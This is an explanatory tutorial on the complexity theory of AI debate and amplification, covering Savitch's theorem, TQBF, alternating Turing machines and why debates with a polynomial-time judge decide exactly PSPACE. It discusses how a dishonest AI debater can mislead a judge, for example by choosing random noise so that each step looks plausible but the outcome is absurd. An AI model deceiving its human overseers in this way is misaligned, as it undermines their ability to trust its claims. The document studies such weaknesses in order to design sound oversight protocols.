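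2. Otherwise, go through every room m in the maze. For each one, use this same procedure to find out whether there is a route from a to m of at most t/2 steps, and then whether there is one from m to b of at most t/2 steps.
3. Answer yes if some m passes both tests, and no if none does.

Suppose a maze has five rooms in a row, with doors from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, and the procedure must decide whether there is a route from room 1 to room 5 in at most four steps. It first tries rooms 1 and 2 as midpoints, but neither is within two steps of room 5. Room 3 works, since the procedure finds a two-step route from 1 to 3 through room 2, and another from 3 to 5 through room 4.

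The procedure calls itself repeatedly but needs little memory, because it tests the two halves one after the other. After testing the first half, it keeps only the answer, erases its working and uses the same memory for the second half. At any moment it stores one midpoint for each level of halving, and which half it is testing. There are log₂ T levels, where T is the longest route worth considering, and each midpoint takes S bits, so the total is about S × log₂ T bits. A route that visits the same room twice contains a detour, so T never needs to exceed the number of rooms, 2ˢ, and the memory needed is about S² bits. For S = 100, this is about 10,000 bits instead of 10³⁰.

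The procedure saves memory but takes far longer than marking rooms would. At each of the 100 levels, it may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, with two tests for each, so the number of single-step checks can reach (2¹⁰¹)¹⁰⁰, a number with about 3,000 digits.

By the theorem, if a nondeterministic machine can solve a problem with memory s(n), where s(n) is at least log n, an ordinary machine can solve it with memory proportional to s(n)². The square of a polynomial is a polynomial, so allowing guesses does not enlarge PSPACE. As the lecture notes *17. Space Complexity* point out, this settles the memory version of the P versus NP question.

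A debate about the maze follows the same procedure but avoids almost all of the work. The procedure has to try every room as a midpoint, because any of them could be on a route, and it has to test both halves. In the debate, Alice names one midpoint and Bob picks the half he thinks has no route. In the five-room maze, Alice names room 3, Bob might pick the half from 3 to 5, Alice names room 4, and the judge checks a single door. If we remove the door from 3 to 4, there is no route from 1 to 5. Alice can still name room 3, but Bob picks the half from 3 to 5, and when she names room 4, he picks the half from 3 to 4, which has no door.

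The debate's length and the procedure's memory use follow the same formula because the transcript and the memory hold the same information. When Savitch's procedure reaches a single door, its memory holds, for each level, a midpoint and a note of which half it is testing. In the transcript of a finished debate, these are Alice's midpoints and Bob's choices. The procedure refills its memory an enormous number of times, while the debaters fill in their transcript once. In the quantified formula, Alice's choice of a midpoint becomes "there exists" and Bob's choice of a half becomes "for all". This translation is the main step in proving Theorem 1.

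Irving and colleagues also came to debate through this correspondence between a recursive procedure and a game. They were trying to understand amplification, another proposal for training AI, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers these, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns from the result and can help with harder questions. They match amplification with the definition of PSPACE as recursion of polynomial depth, and debate with its definition as games of polynomial length. The maze shows an advantage they saw in debate. A person who had to split the question would need to know which of 2¹⁰⁰ rooms to ask about, but in a debate Alice has to find the room. They add that amplification would gain the same advantage if a second AI system, trained to expose inconsistent answers, chose the questions.

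Lipton (2009) writes in *Savitch's Theorem* that the idea behind the proof was already in print in 1965. Philip Lewis, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had shown that a machine can recognise any context-free language, a type defined by simple grammar rules, with memory proportional to log² n. Savitch, then a graduate student under Stephen Cook, realised that their method had little to do with grammar and would work for nondeterministic machines in general. He and Cook telephoned Hartmanis to praise the paper and ask technical questions, but Hartmanis realised what he had missed only when he read their work. Lipton heard part of this story from the people involved and warned that some details might be wrong. He also called it an embarrassment to the field that in almost forty years nobody had reduced the square in the theorem's memory bound or proved it necessary.

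### Steps that involve chance

Bisection stops working as a check on simulations when the steps are random. Suppose the question is how many heads usually come up in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the state is the number of heads so far. Alice claims the total is 1,000, although it is nearly always between 450 and 550.

Alice claims that the midpoint is 500 heads after 500 tosses. Bob picks a half, Alice again claims that every toss in it came up heads, and they continue until they reach a single toss. Alice wins because the judge only has to decide whether a coin can come up heads, even though the probability of 1,000 heads in a row is about one in 10³⁰¹. Irving and colleagues saw this weakness in their protocol. A dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is absurd.

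The debate went wrong because each state can have several successors, as in Savitch's maze, and bisection then settles only whether a route exists. There is a route to 1,000 heads, but the question was what usually happens. Asking how probable each toss was doesn't help the judge, because every sequence of 1,000 tosses is equally improbable, including those with about 500 heads. Totals near 500 are likely because a huge number of sequences lead to them, which the judge can't learn from a single sequence.

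Irving and colleagues solve this problem in theory by making a random seed part of the question. A fixed rule computes all the noise from the seed, which is a string of bits, so each toss has only one possible result and the simulation is deterministic. If Alice claims heads on a toss where the rule gives tails, the judge can check that her claim is false. The PSPACE result therefore covers random simulations too.

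They doubted, however, that realistic AI systems could learn to play this version. With a seed, the debaters have to know the exact state at every midpoint, which an AI system probably can't work out even if it can predict typical behaviour. An honest Alice may know that about half of a very long series of tosses will be heads, but this no longer helps her. If the seed gives 507 heads in 1,000 tosses and she answers 506, her claim is false and Bob can beat her. She could work through all 1,000 tosses, but for 2¹⁰⁰ steps she would need a shortcut to the exact answer, and there may not be one. The problem is worst in chaotic systems such as the weather, where a small error in one state grows quickly and soon makes the predicted state useless.

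Bob could also point to a quantity that behaves implausibly. In the coin example, he could note that heads lead tails by 1,000, when random fluctuations should mostly cancel and leave a lead of a few dozen. Irving and colleagues don't believe that such a quantity always exists. Alternatively, Bob could present a second simulation, just as plausible step by step, that leads to a different conclusion about what to do. But a dishonest debater could use the same tactic to cast doubt on a reasonable simulation. Irving and colleagues left finding a natural way to debate random processes as an open problem, and later work on debaters with limited computing power took it up.

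## Why can every PSPACE problem be settled by such a debate, and no others?

Bisection lets two debaters settle a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps in less than a page. Theorem 1 requires a more general method, one that builds a judge for any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues take this method from the theorem in Sipser's textbook that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that theorem, which involves turning an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a quantified formula and keeping the formula short. The converse, that no such debate can decide a problem outside PSPACE, has a separate and easier proof.

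### Turning a computation into one claim

A problem is in PSPACE if some Turing machine solves it using at most p(n) memory cells on questions of length n, where p is a polynomial. The machine has a tape of these cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step it looks up the current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A configuration of the machine consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the internal state.

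Suppose the tape has 100 cells, each holding 0 or 1, and the machine has ten internal states. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible tapes, 100 head positions and ten states, which makes 1,000 × 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, slightly fewer than 2¹¹⁰. Writing one down takes 111 bits: 100 for the tape, seven for the head's position and four for the state. In general, the number of configurations is at most 2 to the power c × p(n), where c depends only on the machine. A run that stops never repeats a configuration, so it takes fewer steps than there are configurations.

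The machine might accept in many configurations, with different symbols left on its tape. Bun (2023), in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, has the machine erase its tape and return its head to the left end before it stops, so that only one accepting configuration remains. The answer is then yes exactly when the starting configuration leads to the accepting configuration within T steps (T is 2¹¹⁰ in the example). Mennicke (2025), in *Polynomial Space and Games*, leaves the machine as it is and adds another "there exists" for the final configuration. Alice would then open the debate by naming that configuration.

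Mennicke also asks students how the translation can determine T in advance. The polynomial p and the constant c depend only on the machine, so the translation can calculate the exponent from the question's length with a few multiplications.

### A formula that doubles at every level

Reach(a, b, t) is the claim that configuration a leads to configuration b in at most t steps, where t is a power of two. Reach(a, b, 1) is true if a and b are the same or the machine gets from a to b in one step. The judge can check a step by comparing the two configurations cell by cell. Cells away from the head must stay the same, and everything else must change as the machine's rules prescribe.

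For larger t, Savitch's halving suggests the formula

Reach(a, b, t) = ∃m [Reach(a, m, t/2) and Reach(m, b, t/2)].

This formula is correct but far too long, because Reach appears twice on the right. For t = 4 it expands to three midpoints and four one-step claims, and for t = 8 to seven midpoints and eight one-step claims. For t = 2¹¹⁰ there are about 10³³ one-step claims, too many for any polynomial-time judge to read.

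This formula is exponentially longer than the original question, so it does not prove that NP = PSPACE, though Mennicke shows it to students as an apparent proof. All its quantifiers are ∃, so deciding whether it is true is a satisfiability problem, and satisfiability is in NP. But an NP procedure for it may take time polynomial in that greater length. In a debate, Alice would have to write out the entire computation in one move, and Bob would have nothing to do.

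### Replacing "and" with "for all"

"3 is prime and 5 is prime" means the same as "for all x in {3, 5}, x is prime", but the second version mentions primality only once. The same change shortens the formula:

Reach(a, b, t) = ∃m ∀(u, v) ∈ {(a, m), (m, b)} Reach(u, v, t/2).

The right side now has one copy of Reach instead of two, but every level adds a universal quantifier, which lets Bob choose one of the two halves.

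The variables of a quantified Boolean formula are bits, with no built-in way to restrict a pair (u, v) to two possibilities. Bun and Mennicke both let u and v range over everything and put the restriction inside the formula:

∃m ∀u ∀v [if (u = a and v = m) or (u = m and v = b), then Reach(u, v, t/2)].

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the other pairs don't affect whether the formula is true. In the game, Bob loses if he writes one of them.

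In University of Washington's *Lecture 29*, Bob chooses a half with a single bit x, and Alice copies out the matching pair:

∃m ∀x ∃u ∃v [(if x = 1, then u = a and v = m) and (if x = 0, then u = m and v = b) and Reach(u, v, t/2)].

Here Alice writes the pair, so a wrong copy has to count against her, which is why "and" joins the copying conditions to Reach. With "if … then" instead, Alice could win every debate by miscopying the pair on purpose, since that would make the "if" part false. Bun's version needs "if … then" because with "and", Bob could win every debate by writing an irrelevant pair.

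In Bun's version, each level adds three new configurations (m, u and v) and four comparisons between configurations. For the machine with 100 cells, each level therefore adds 333 variables and 444 single-bit comparisons. After 110 levels, the formula has 36,630 variables for midpoints and pairs, 48,840 comparisons, and one copy of the one-step check, compared with 10³³ copies in the first attempt. The number of symbols added per level and the number of levels are both proportional to p(n), so the total is proportional to p(n)². Variable names get longer as the number of variables grows, which adds a little more, but the formula's length stays polynomial.

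One tidying step is left. The quantifiers for the smaller claims are still buried inside the "if … then", while Theorem 1 needs them all at the front. Bun moves them to the left. This doesn't change the meaning, because the outer conditions never mention the inner variables. The result is

∃m₁ ∀(u₁, v₁) ∃m₂ ∀(u₂, v₂) … followed by a test without quantifiers.

### The judge's checks

That test is the judge H. It reads the question and the moves, and works as follows, with d for the number of rounds:

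1. Write down the starting configuration for the question, u₀, and the accepting configuration, v₀. Alice's opening claim is that u₀ leads to v₀ within 2ᵈ steps.
2. For each round i, in order, check that Alice's midpoint mᵢ is a genuine configuration of the machine. If it isn't, Bob wins.
3. In the same round, check that Bob's pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) is either (uᵢ₋₁, mᵢ) or (mᵢ, vᵢ₋₁). If it is neither, Alice wins.
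4. After the last round, check whether the two configurations in Bob's final pair are equal or whether the machine gets from the first to the second in one step. If so, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

The first debater to break a rule loses, whatever happens later. Midpoints need checking because some bit strings don't describe a configuration of the machine. For example, seven bits can encode 128 head positions, but the tape has only 100 cells, so a midpoint that puts the head on cell 120 is invalid.

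The judge compares a few configurations per round, which takes total time roughly proportional to p(n)², and it never runs the machine for more than one step.

A small example is a machine whose memory is a three-bit number that starts at 000. Each step adds 2 and drops any overflow, so the number is always even and never reaches 111. Alice has to argue that it does reach 111. The machine has eight configurations, so three rounds of debate are enough for the judge to decide.

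| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's midpoint | Bob's pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 leads to 111 within 8 steps | 101 | (000, 101) |
| 2 | 000 leads to 101 within 4 steps | 100 | (100, 101) |
| 3 | 100 leads to 101 within 2 steps | 101 | (100, 101) |

The judge finds that all the moves are legal, adds 2 to 100, gets 110, not 101, and declares Bob the winner. In the last round, Alice named one end of the disputed segment as its midpoint. The rules allow this because "at most t steps" includes zero steps, but it only moved the false claim into the other half.

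Here Bob could, without simulating anything, pick the half that starts with an even number and ends with an odd one, because there is always such a half. For most computations, nobody knows a shortcut like this.

Now let the machine add 1 at each step, so that it does reach 111, after seven steps. Alice can answer truthfully throughout, and Bob has no legal way to win. If she names 100 in the first round, he might write the pair (101, 100). The machine can't get from 101 to 100 within four steps, but Alice never claimed that it could, so the judge rejects the pair.

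The winning strategies are the same as in the maze debate. If a path exists, Alice keeps naming its middle, and otherwise Bob keeps picking a half that is false. After d rounds, whoever is right therefore wins the judge's one-step check, which completes the proof of Theorem 1.

### Dummy moves and the first speaker

The formula in Theorem 1 alternates strictly between Alice and Bob. The debate above also alternates strictly if a whole midpoint counts as one move. If the rules allowed only one bit per turn, then while Alice spelled out a midpoint, Bob would add dummy bits, like the dummy variables of the formula game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that forced alternation at most doubles the length of a debate.

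If the rules require Bob to speak first, his opening move is also a dummy move. The judge ignores what he writes, and Alice then names her first midpoint.

The order of speaking matters more when the number of moves is fixed. A debate with one move by Alice decides the problems in NP, while one move by Bob decides those in coNP, the class of problems whose no answers have short proofs. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. Adding a dummy move to change who speaks first would turn a one-move debate into a two-move debate, which may be more powerful. A polynomial number of moves plus one is still polynomial, so the extra move makes no difference for PSPACE.

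The debaters can also swap roles. An ordinary machine that solves a problem can be made to solve the opposite problem by exchanging its yes and no answers. Bob could therefore name the midpoints to defend the claim that the machine reaches its rejecting configuration, while Alice picks the halves.

### One judge for all of PSPACE

So far the judge has been a program, which is enough for Theorem 1. To prove that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, we also have to write the judge's test as a Boolean formula. The comparisons are easy, since "u = a" means that each bit of u equals the matching bit of a. For the one-step check, Mennicke reuses the method from the Cook–Levin theorem, the 1971 result that made satisfiability the standard hard problem in NP. There is one variable for each internal state, one for each head position, and one for each combination of a cell and a symbol.

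For the 100-cell machine, this takes 310 variables per configuration instead of 111, but makes the rules easy to write. For example, suppose a rule applies in state 3 when the head reads a 0. For cell 7, the formula says that if the variables for "state 3", "head on cell 7" and "0 in cell 7" are all true in the first configuration, then certain other variables are true in the second. The formula includes such a condition for every cell and every rule. It also requires exactly one state variable and exactly one position variable to be true, which corresponds to the judge's check on midpoints.

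For every PSPACE problem, a polynomial-time algorithm can therefore translate each question into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. Fortnow notes that Stockmeyer and Meyer's original proof of this used the techniques of Savitch's theorem.

One judge could handle all of PSPACE by first translating each question into a formula and then having the debaters play the formula game. Only the translation would depend on the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for TQBF would also prove that P = PSPACE, because it would work on the translated questions too.

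### Searching every debate in polynomial memory

Conversely, for any polynomial-time judge H and any debate of k moves of ℓ bits each, where k and ℓ are polynomial in the length of the question, an ordinary program can work out who wins under optimal play. It uses the depth-first search from the formula game, with longer moves. The program tries each possible next move in turn, keeping only the result and reusing the memory, and runs H when all k moves are in place. As before, Alice wins a position on her own turn if at least one possible move leads to a win for her, and on Bob's turn only if all of them do.

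The program has to store the current line of play, which is kℓ bits, and one bit for each move in that line to record the result so far. It also needs working memory for H, which is polynomial because a machine can visit only polynomially many cells in polynomial time. It doesn't need a list of the moves it has already tried, because if it goes through the possible moves in numerical order, the current move determines the next one. The total is polynomial, so the problem is in PSPACE.

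How much memory the search needs depends on what it stores at each level. For TQBF, Bun and the University of Washington's *TQBF* allow for a new copy of the formula at each level, with one more variable filled in, so a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 symbols takes about 100,000 symbols of memory. In lecture notes from UMass Amherst, the search stores only one variable's value at each level, so one copy of the formula and 100 bits are enough. Either method works for the proof, which only requires memory polynomial in the formula's size.

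The program needs little memory but may take a very long time, because it may have to visit all 2 to the power kℓ possible debates. In the debate about the 100-cell machine, each round takes 333 bits, so 110 rounds take 36,630. One such debate fits in less than five kilobytes, but the number of possible debates has about 11,000 digits. Running the machine itself would take 111 bits of memory and fewer than 2¹¹⁰ steps, a number with 34 digits. Turning a problem into a debate and then searching the debate is therefore not a practical way to solve it, and the search is useful only for proving that the memory stays polynomial.

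The search considers every string that either debater could write, including moves that only a debater with unlimited computing power would find. So even debaters with unlimited computing power can't settle problems outside PSPACE if the judge runs in polynomial time and the transcript has polynomial length.

One problem provably beyond that limit concerns regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings, such as "any string of 0s and 1s with two 0s in a row". The notation in this problem also allows squaring, which joins two copies of a pattern, so seven squarings turn a single 0 into a string of 128 zeros. The problem is to decide whether a given pattern covers every possible string. Fortnow recounts that Meyer and Stockmeyer proved in 1972 that this takes exponential memory, so no debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide it, even between perfect debaters. Bisection fails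 because the patterns can describe computations with exponentially large configurations, and a debater couldn't write out even one midpoint.

The two halves of the proof also give Savitch's theorem for polynomial memory. The formula for Reach expresses only that some path exists, so it also works for nondeterministic machines. Mennicke proves the translation for these machines from the start. A nondeterministic machine with polynomial memory therefore has a debate, and an ordinary program can search that debate with polynomial memory. The University of Washington proof of Savitch's theorem works this way, by evaluating the game about paths.

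Both directions were known before 2018. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved them in *Alternation* (1981) for machines whose choices belong to two opposed players. They showed that a computation using s cells of memory can be turned into a game whose length is proportional to s², and that searching a game of length t takes memory proportional to t. In 2005, Fortnow described the same result in terms of two players who write down bits for a polynomial-time judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which Irving also co-authored, credits Chandra and colleagues with introducing the question "with different terminology".

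### Polynomial games and polynomial recursion

The search procedure calls itself on positions one move longer, so its recursion depth equals the number of moves. This is why PSPACE can be described both as games of polynomial length and as recursion of polynomial depth. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification in 2018, and this correspondence led from amplification to debate for Irving and colleagues, who also compared the two methods part by part.

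They divide amplification into three modules. A Questioner splits a question into subquestions, an Answerer answers them, and a Checker combines the answers. In the search above, the Questioner would list the positions after the next move, the Answerer would name the winner of each, and the Checker would apply the "at least one" or "all" rule. In a debate, the Answerer corresponds to one debater, the Questioner to the other, and the Checker to the judge. However, the Questioner learns to imitate the subquestions that people ask, while a debater learns to beat its opponent.

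Debate and amplification can differ in practicality even though they have the same complexity class. Suppose there are 1,024 possible vacation destinations and a person can compare any two. A debate needs only two moves. In amplification, the person could ask for the best destination in each half of the list and compare the two answers, which takes ten levels of halving. Complexity classes are too coarse to distinguish two moves from ten levels, but the difference may matter a good deal to a person who has to supervise the process.

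Irving and colleagues also call the equivalence approximate because a debate produces one verdict on the whole exchange, whereas amplification gives feedback on each step, and its simplest versions learn from examples instead of from wins and losses. They think either method could borrow these features from the other. The methods also rely on people slightly differently. Debate requires that lies be harder to tell than to refute in front of a human judge, while standard amplification requires that they be harder to tell than to question, and a person also asks the questions. A lie that no person would think to ask about could therefore go undetected in amplification, but a debate can expose it if Bob notices it and the judge can follow his objection.

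## What is an alternating Turing machine, and how does it match a debate?

A debate combines two kinds of choice, because Alice needs only one good move on her turn but must be able to answer every move Bob could make. An alternating Turing machine is a computer that can make both kinds of choice. Chandra and colleagues' theorems about these machines also show what changes when a debate can run longer or the judge has less memory.

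### Existential and universal choices

A nondeterministic machine, like the one in Savitch's maze, accepts if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. NP consists of the problems that such machines solve in polynomial time, because the successful choices can serve as a witness. Fortnow thinks "existential machine" would have been a better name.

An ordinary machine can imitate a nondeterministic one by trying every sequence of choices. If each step offers two options, a run of t steps has 2ᵗ sequences. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, reduced the time to 2 raised to a multiple of t/√log t. They divide the run into short segments and list every pattern in which the machine could move between blocks of its memory. For each pattern, they solve one constraint problem with the methods that refuted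 the exponential time hypothesis. The result settles a conjecture by Lipton. It doesn't decide whether P equals NP, because the time is still far from polynomial.

A machine can also be universal, meaning that it accepts only if every sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer, and independently Dexter Kozen, combined the two kinds of machine in papers for the same 1976 conference. The three published a joint version, *Alternation*, in 1981.

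In an alternating machine, every state that doesn't end the computation is either existential or universal. Each configuration has a value, which depends on the configurations that can follow it:

- An accepting configuration has value 1 and a rejecting configuration has value 0.
- An existential configuration has value 1 if at least one of its successors has value 1.
- A universal configuration has value 1 if all of its successors have value 1.

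The machine accepts a question if its starting configuration has value 1. A nondeterministic machine is the special case with no universal states.

Chandra and colleagues also allowed negating states, which have one successor and take the opposite of its value. They showed that a machine can replace these states by tracking whether it has passed an odd number of negations. If it has, it swaps "at least one" with "all" and acceptance with rejection. In a debate, this would amount to Alice and Bob swapping sides.

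### A machine with six configurations

Suppose a machine can reach six configurations on some question: start, a, b, c, accept and reject. One way to find their values is to label them all unknown, then go through the list repeatedly, working out each label from the labels of the previous pass.

| Configuration | Type | Successors | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
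| start | existential | a, b | ? | ? | ? | 1 |
| a | universal | accept, reject | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | universal | c, accept | ? | ? | 1 | 1 |
| c | existential | b, accept | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | final | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| reject | final | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In pass 2, a gets the value 0 because one of its successors is reject, and c gets the value 1 because one of its successors is accept. Both successors of b now have value 1, so b gets 1 in pass 3. The starting configuration then gets 1 in pass 4, so the machine accepts. In the game, Alice moves to b. She wins if Bob then moves to accept, and if he moves to c, she wins by moving from there to accept.

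If all the choices were existential, configuration a would also have value 1, because accept is one of its successors. But a is universal, so Bob can choose reject, which gives a value 0.

The machine can also loop, because Alice may return from c to b and Bob may move to c again. She has no reason to do this here, since she can move from c to accept. If we delete that step, Bob can move from b to c every time. The labels of start, b and c then stay unknown however many passes we make, so the machine neither accepts nor rejects.

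To rule this out, we can add a clock that makes the machine reject after as many steps as it has configurations. Alice can still force a win whenever she could without the clock. Every pass settles at least one new label until the labels stop changing, so six configurations need at most six passes. This means that if Alice can force a win, she can do it within six steps.

### Translating between machines and debates

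The parts of an alternating machine correspond to the parts of a debate:

| Alternating machine | Debate |
|---|---|
| Existential state | Alice's turn |
| Universal state | Bob's turn |
| Final phase without choices | The judge H |
| Acceptance | A win for Alice |
| One computation path | One line of play |
| Running time | Length of the debate plus the judge's running time |
| Memory | What remains available from one move to the next |

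An alternating Turing machine can simulate a debate by writing Alice's moves bit by bit with existential choices and Bob's with universal choices. It then runs H, which involves no choices. With k moves of ℓ bits each, the machine takes about kℓ steps plus the running time of H, which is polynomial if k, ℓ and the running time of H are.

Converting a machine into a debate is slightly harder, because the machine's existential and universal choices may come in any order, and the order may depend on earlier choices. To handle this, both debaters write a bit at every step. The judge replays the machine from the transcript, using Alice's bit in an existential state and Bob's in a universal state, and ignores the other bit. If some states have more than two successors, the debaters write a few bits instead of one. A machine that runs for a polynomial number of steps therefore becomes a debate of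 polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge.

So the problems in Theorem 1 are exactly those that alternating machines solve in polynomial time, a class called AP. The remaining step is to compare AP with PSPACE.

### Alternating time and ordinary memory

An ordinary machine can imitate f steps of an alternating machine using memory proportional to f, if f is at least the length of the question. It searches the tree of choices depth-first, like the program that searches every possible debate. But storing every configuration on a path would exceed that memory, because a path can contain f configurations and each can take up f cells. That is about f² cells in total, or a million for a run of 1,000 steps.

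Chandra and colleagues avoid this by storing only the current configuration and the list of choices that led to it. To go back one step, the machine deletes the last choice and replays the others from the start. This is slow, but for 1,000 steps it uses only a few thousand cells.

If only Alice makes choices, slightly less memory is enough. Ben Daniel (2026) proved in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* that an ordinary machine can simulate t nondeterministic steps with memory proportional to t/√log t. The method counts the sequences of choices that lead to acceptance, and it also works for machines that toss coins.

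Conversely, if a machine uses f cells of memory, an alternating machine can do the same job in time proportional to f², even if the original machine is nondeterministic. The proof uses bisection, which takes about f rounds, each with about f steps to write down the midpoint.

Bisection doesn't help when a computation uses nearly as many cells as it has steps, because writing down each midpoint then takes about as long as running the computation. Dymond and Tompa found a different method for this case, and Williams cites their result that alternating time proportional to t/log t is enough for any computation of t steps, however much memory it uses.

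Converting alternating time to memory and back can therefore square the bound, but the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. So AP = PSPACE, which gives both Theorem 1 and its converse.

### Long debates with little memory

In Theorem 1, a polynomial limit on the length of the debate also keeps the transcript short enough to store. If the debate instead runs for exponentially many moves while the judge keeps only polynomially many bits, new moves have to overwrite old ones, and the judge rules on what is left at the end. An alternating machine with polynomial memory works this way, and Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

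They can't solve more because an ordinary machine can work out the result in time exponential in the alternating machine's memory. Suppose that memory is 100 bits, counting the machine's position and internal state. A run may last for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so with two options per step there could be 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ lines of play, too many to search even in exponential time. But there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ different configurations, and the value of each depends only on what can follow it, not on how the machine got there. An ordinary machine can therefore list all the configurations and label them in passes, as in the example with six. It needs at most 2¹⁰⁰ passes over a list of 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

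Proving the converse requires a new kind of debate. A computation that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may use nearly 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells, so Alice can't bisect it by writing down the memory contents at the midpoint. Instead, she makes a claim about the contents of one cell at one time and supports it with claims about the earlier cell contents that determine it. Bob picks one of those claims to dispute.

### A debate about one cell at a time

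Suppose a machine reads a row of digits from left to right, and its state, "even" or "odd", records whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state. We can write a configuration as a single row of symbols by putting the state immediately before the digit the machine is about to read. The computation on 101 is as follows, with a dash for a blank.

| Time | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Place 6 |
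|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | odd | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | odd | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | even | – | – |

The machine's rules determine each symbol from four symbols one step earlier: the one in the same place, the one to its left and the two to its right. The state may have moved in from either side. If it came from the right, the machine's move depended on the symbol it was reading, which was two places to the right.

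Suppose Alice has to argue that the number of 1s is odd. She claims that the symbol in place 4 at time 3 is "odd", and names four earlier symbols that would produce it. The judge checks that they do. Bob then disputes one of the four, which becomes the next claim.

| Claim in dispute | Alice's four symbols | True symbols | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 3, place 4: odd | even, 1, –, – | odd, 1, –, – | Time 2, place 3: even |
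| Time 2, place 3: even | odd, 1, 1, – | odd, 0, 1, – | Time 1, place 3: 1 |
| Time 1, place 3: 1 | 1, 1, 1, – | 1, 0, 1, – | Time 0, place 3: 1 |

Place 3 at time 0 holds the second digit of the question. The judge looks it up, finds a 0, and declares Bob the winner.

If Alice's claim is false, at least one of her four symbols must be false, because four true symbols could produce only the true result. So Bob can always find a false claim to dispute, and each round moves the dispute back one time step until the judge can look up the answer. If Alice's claim is true, she can name the four true symbols, and whichever one Bob picks will be true.

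The judge needs to store only a step number, a tape position and a symbol, plus Alice's four symbols while Bob chooses. For a one-tape machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, this takes a little over 200 bits, even though a single configuration may fill 2¹⁰⁰ cells. But the debate may take 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, whereas bisection takes 100 rounds when the configurations are short.

Alice can contradict herself in this debate without the judge noticing, since the judge has already erased her earlier claims. This doesn't help her, because Bob only has to know which of her current claims is false. His strategy depends on the computation being deterministic, so that every place has one true symbol at every time. If the machine were nondeterministic, Alice could describe one run when Bob disputed a symbol on the left and a different run when he disputed one on the right, and no single claim would have to be false.

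### Which limit matters

The same protocol works on a smaller scale. If a computation takes n³ steps, the judge needs only about 3 log₂ n bits to store the time and the same number to store the place. So alternating machines with logarithmic memory can solve every problem in P. The question doesn't count towards this memory, because the machine can read it but not write over it. These machines can't solve problems outside P, because logarithmic memory allows only polynomially many configurations, which an ordinary machine can label in polynomial time.

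Chandra and colleagues describe these results as a shift by one level. In the table, L is the class of problems an ordinary machine can solve with logarithmic memory, and EXPSPACE is the class it can solve with at most exponential memory.

| Limit on the machine | Without choices | With existential and universal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic memory | L | P |
| Polynomial time | P | PSPACE |
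| Polynomial memory | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Exponential time | EXPTIME | EXPSPACE |

For debates with polynomially many moves, the class of decidable problems is PSPACE if the judge can keep the whole transcript, and P if the judge has only logarithmic memory. If the judge has polynomial memory and the debate can run for exponentially many moves, the class rises to EXPTIME. If the judge can also store the exponentially long transcript, the class is EXPSPACE.

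EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so debates with polynomial memory and no polynomial limit on length can decide problems that no polynomial-time procedure can solve alone. Nobody has proved the same for the debates in Theorem 1. But a debate that lasts 2¹⁰⁰ rounds is useless for supervision, however little work the judge does in each round.

Extra length helps only if the debaters keep taking turns. Chandra and colleagues include a theorem by Allan Borodin about machines that use S cells of memory and at most A blocks of choices, each made by one player. An ordinary machine can simulate them with memory proportional to A × S + S², which is polynomial if A and S are. So if Alice and Bob make only polynomially many speeches, the class is still PSPACE, even if each speech is exponentially long and the judge, with polynomial memory, keeps only part of it.

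The proof uses Savitch's theorem. While only Alice is choosing, S² cells are enough to determine whether she can get from one configuration to another, as in the maze, however long the route is. The same holds while only Bob is choosing. Only a change of speaker adds a level to the search, and each level takes S more cells. This does not keep the space small in the debate about single cells, because Alice and Bob take turns in every round, possibly 2¹⁰⁰ times.

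The difference between length and memory also explains an apparent disagreement about amplification, which Irving and colleagues match with PSPACE. A later Alignment Forum post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, places it in EXPTIME (also called EXP) while leaving debate at PSPACE. HCH is an idealised form of amplification in which a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. In the weak version, every question and answer is an ordinary text of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues limit the recursion to polynomial depth, but reaching EXPTIME requires exponential depth. The post therefore doesn't show that amplification is stronger than debate under the same limits, since a debate also reaches EXPTIME if it can run for exponentially many moves with polynomial memory.

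In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) found the same pattern in language models that call themselves on subtasks. Each call starts with a fresh context (the text the model can attend to) and returns only its answer. With contexts of length S and no limit on nesting depth, such a model can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S. One of their two proofs uses the theorem about alternating memory. A model that works in a single context and summarises old text to make room can solve only problems that fit in memory of size S.

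For the time-exponential result, each context holds the question and the indices of a time step and a memory cell, much like the judge's notes in the debate about single cells. But a recursive procedure has no Bob to pick one claim, so it has to check every earlier symbol that the current one depends on. With four symbols per step, the number of calls could grow to 4ᵗ over t steps unless the procedure stores and reuses answers. In a debate, Bob disputes at most t of these claims.

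### Alternation as parallel computing

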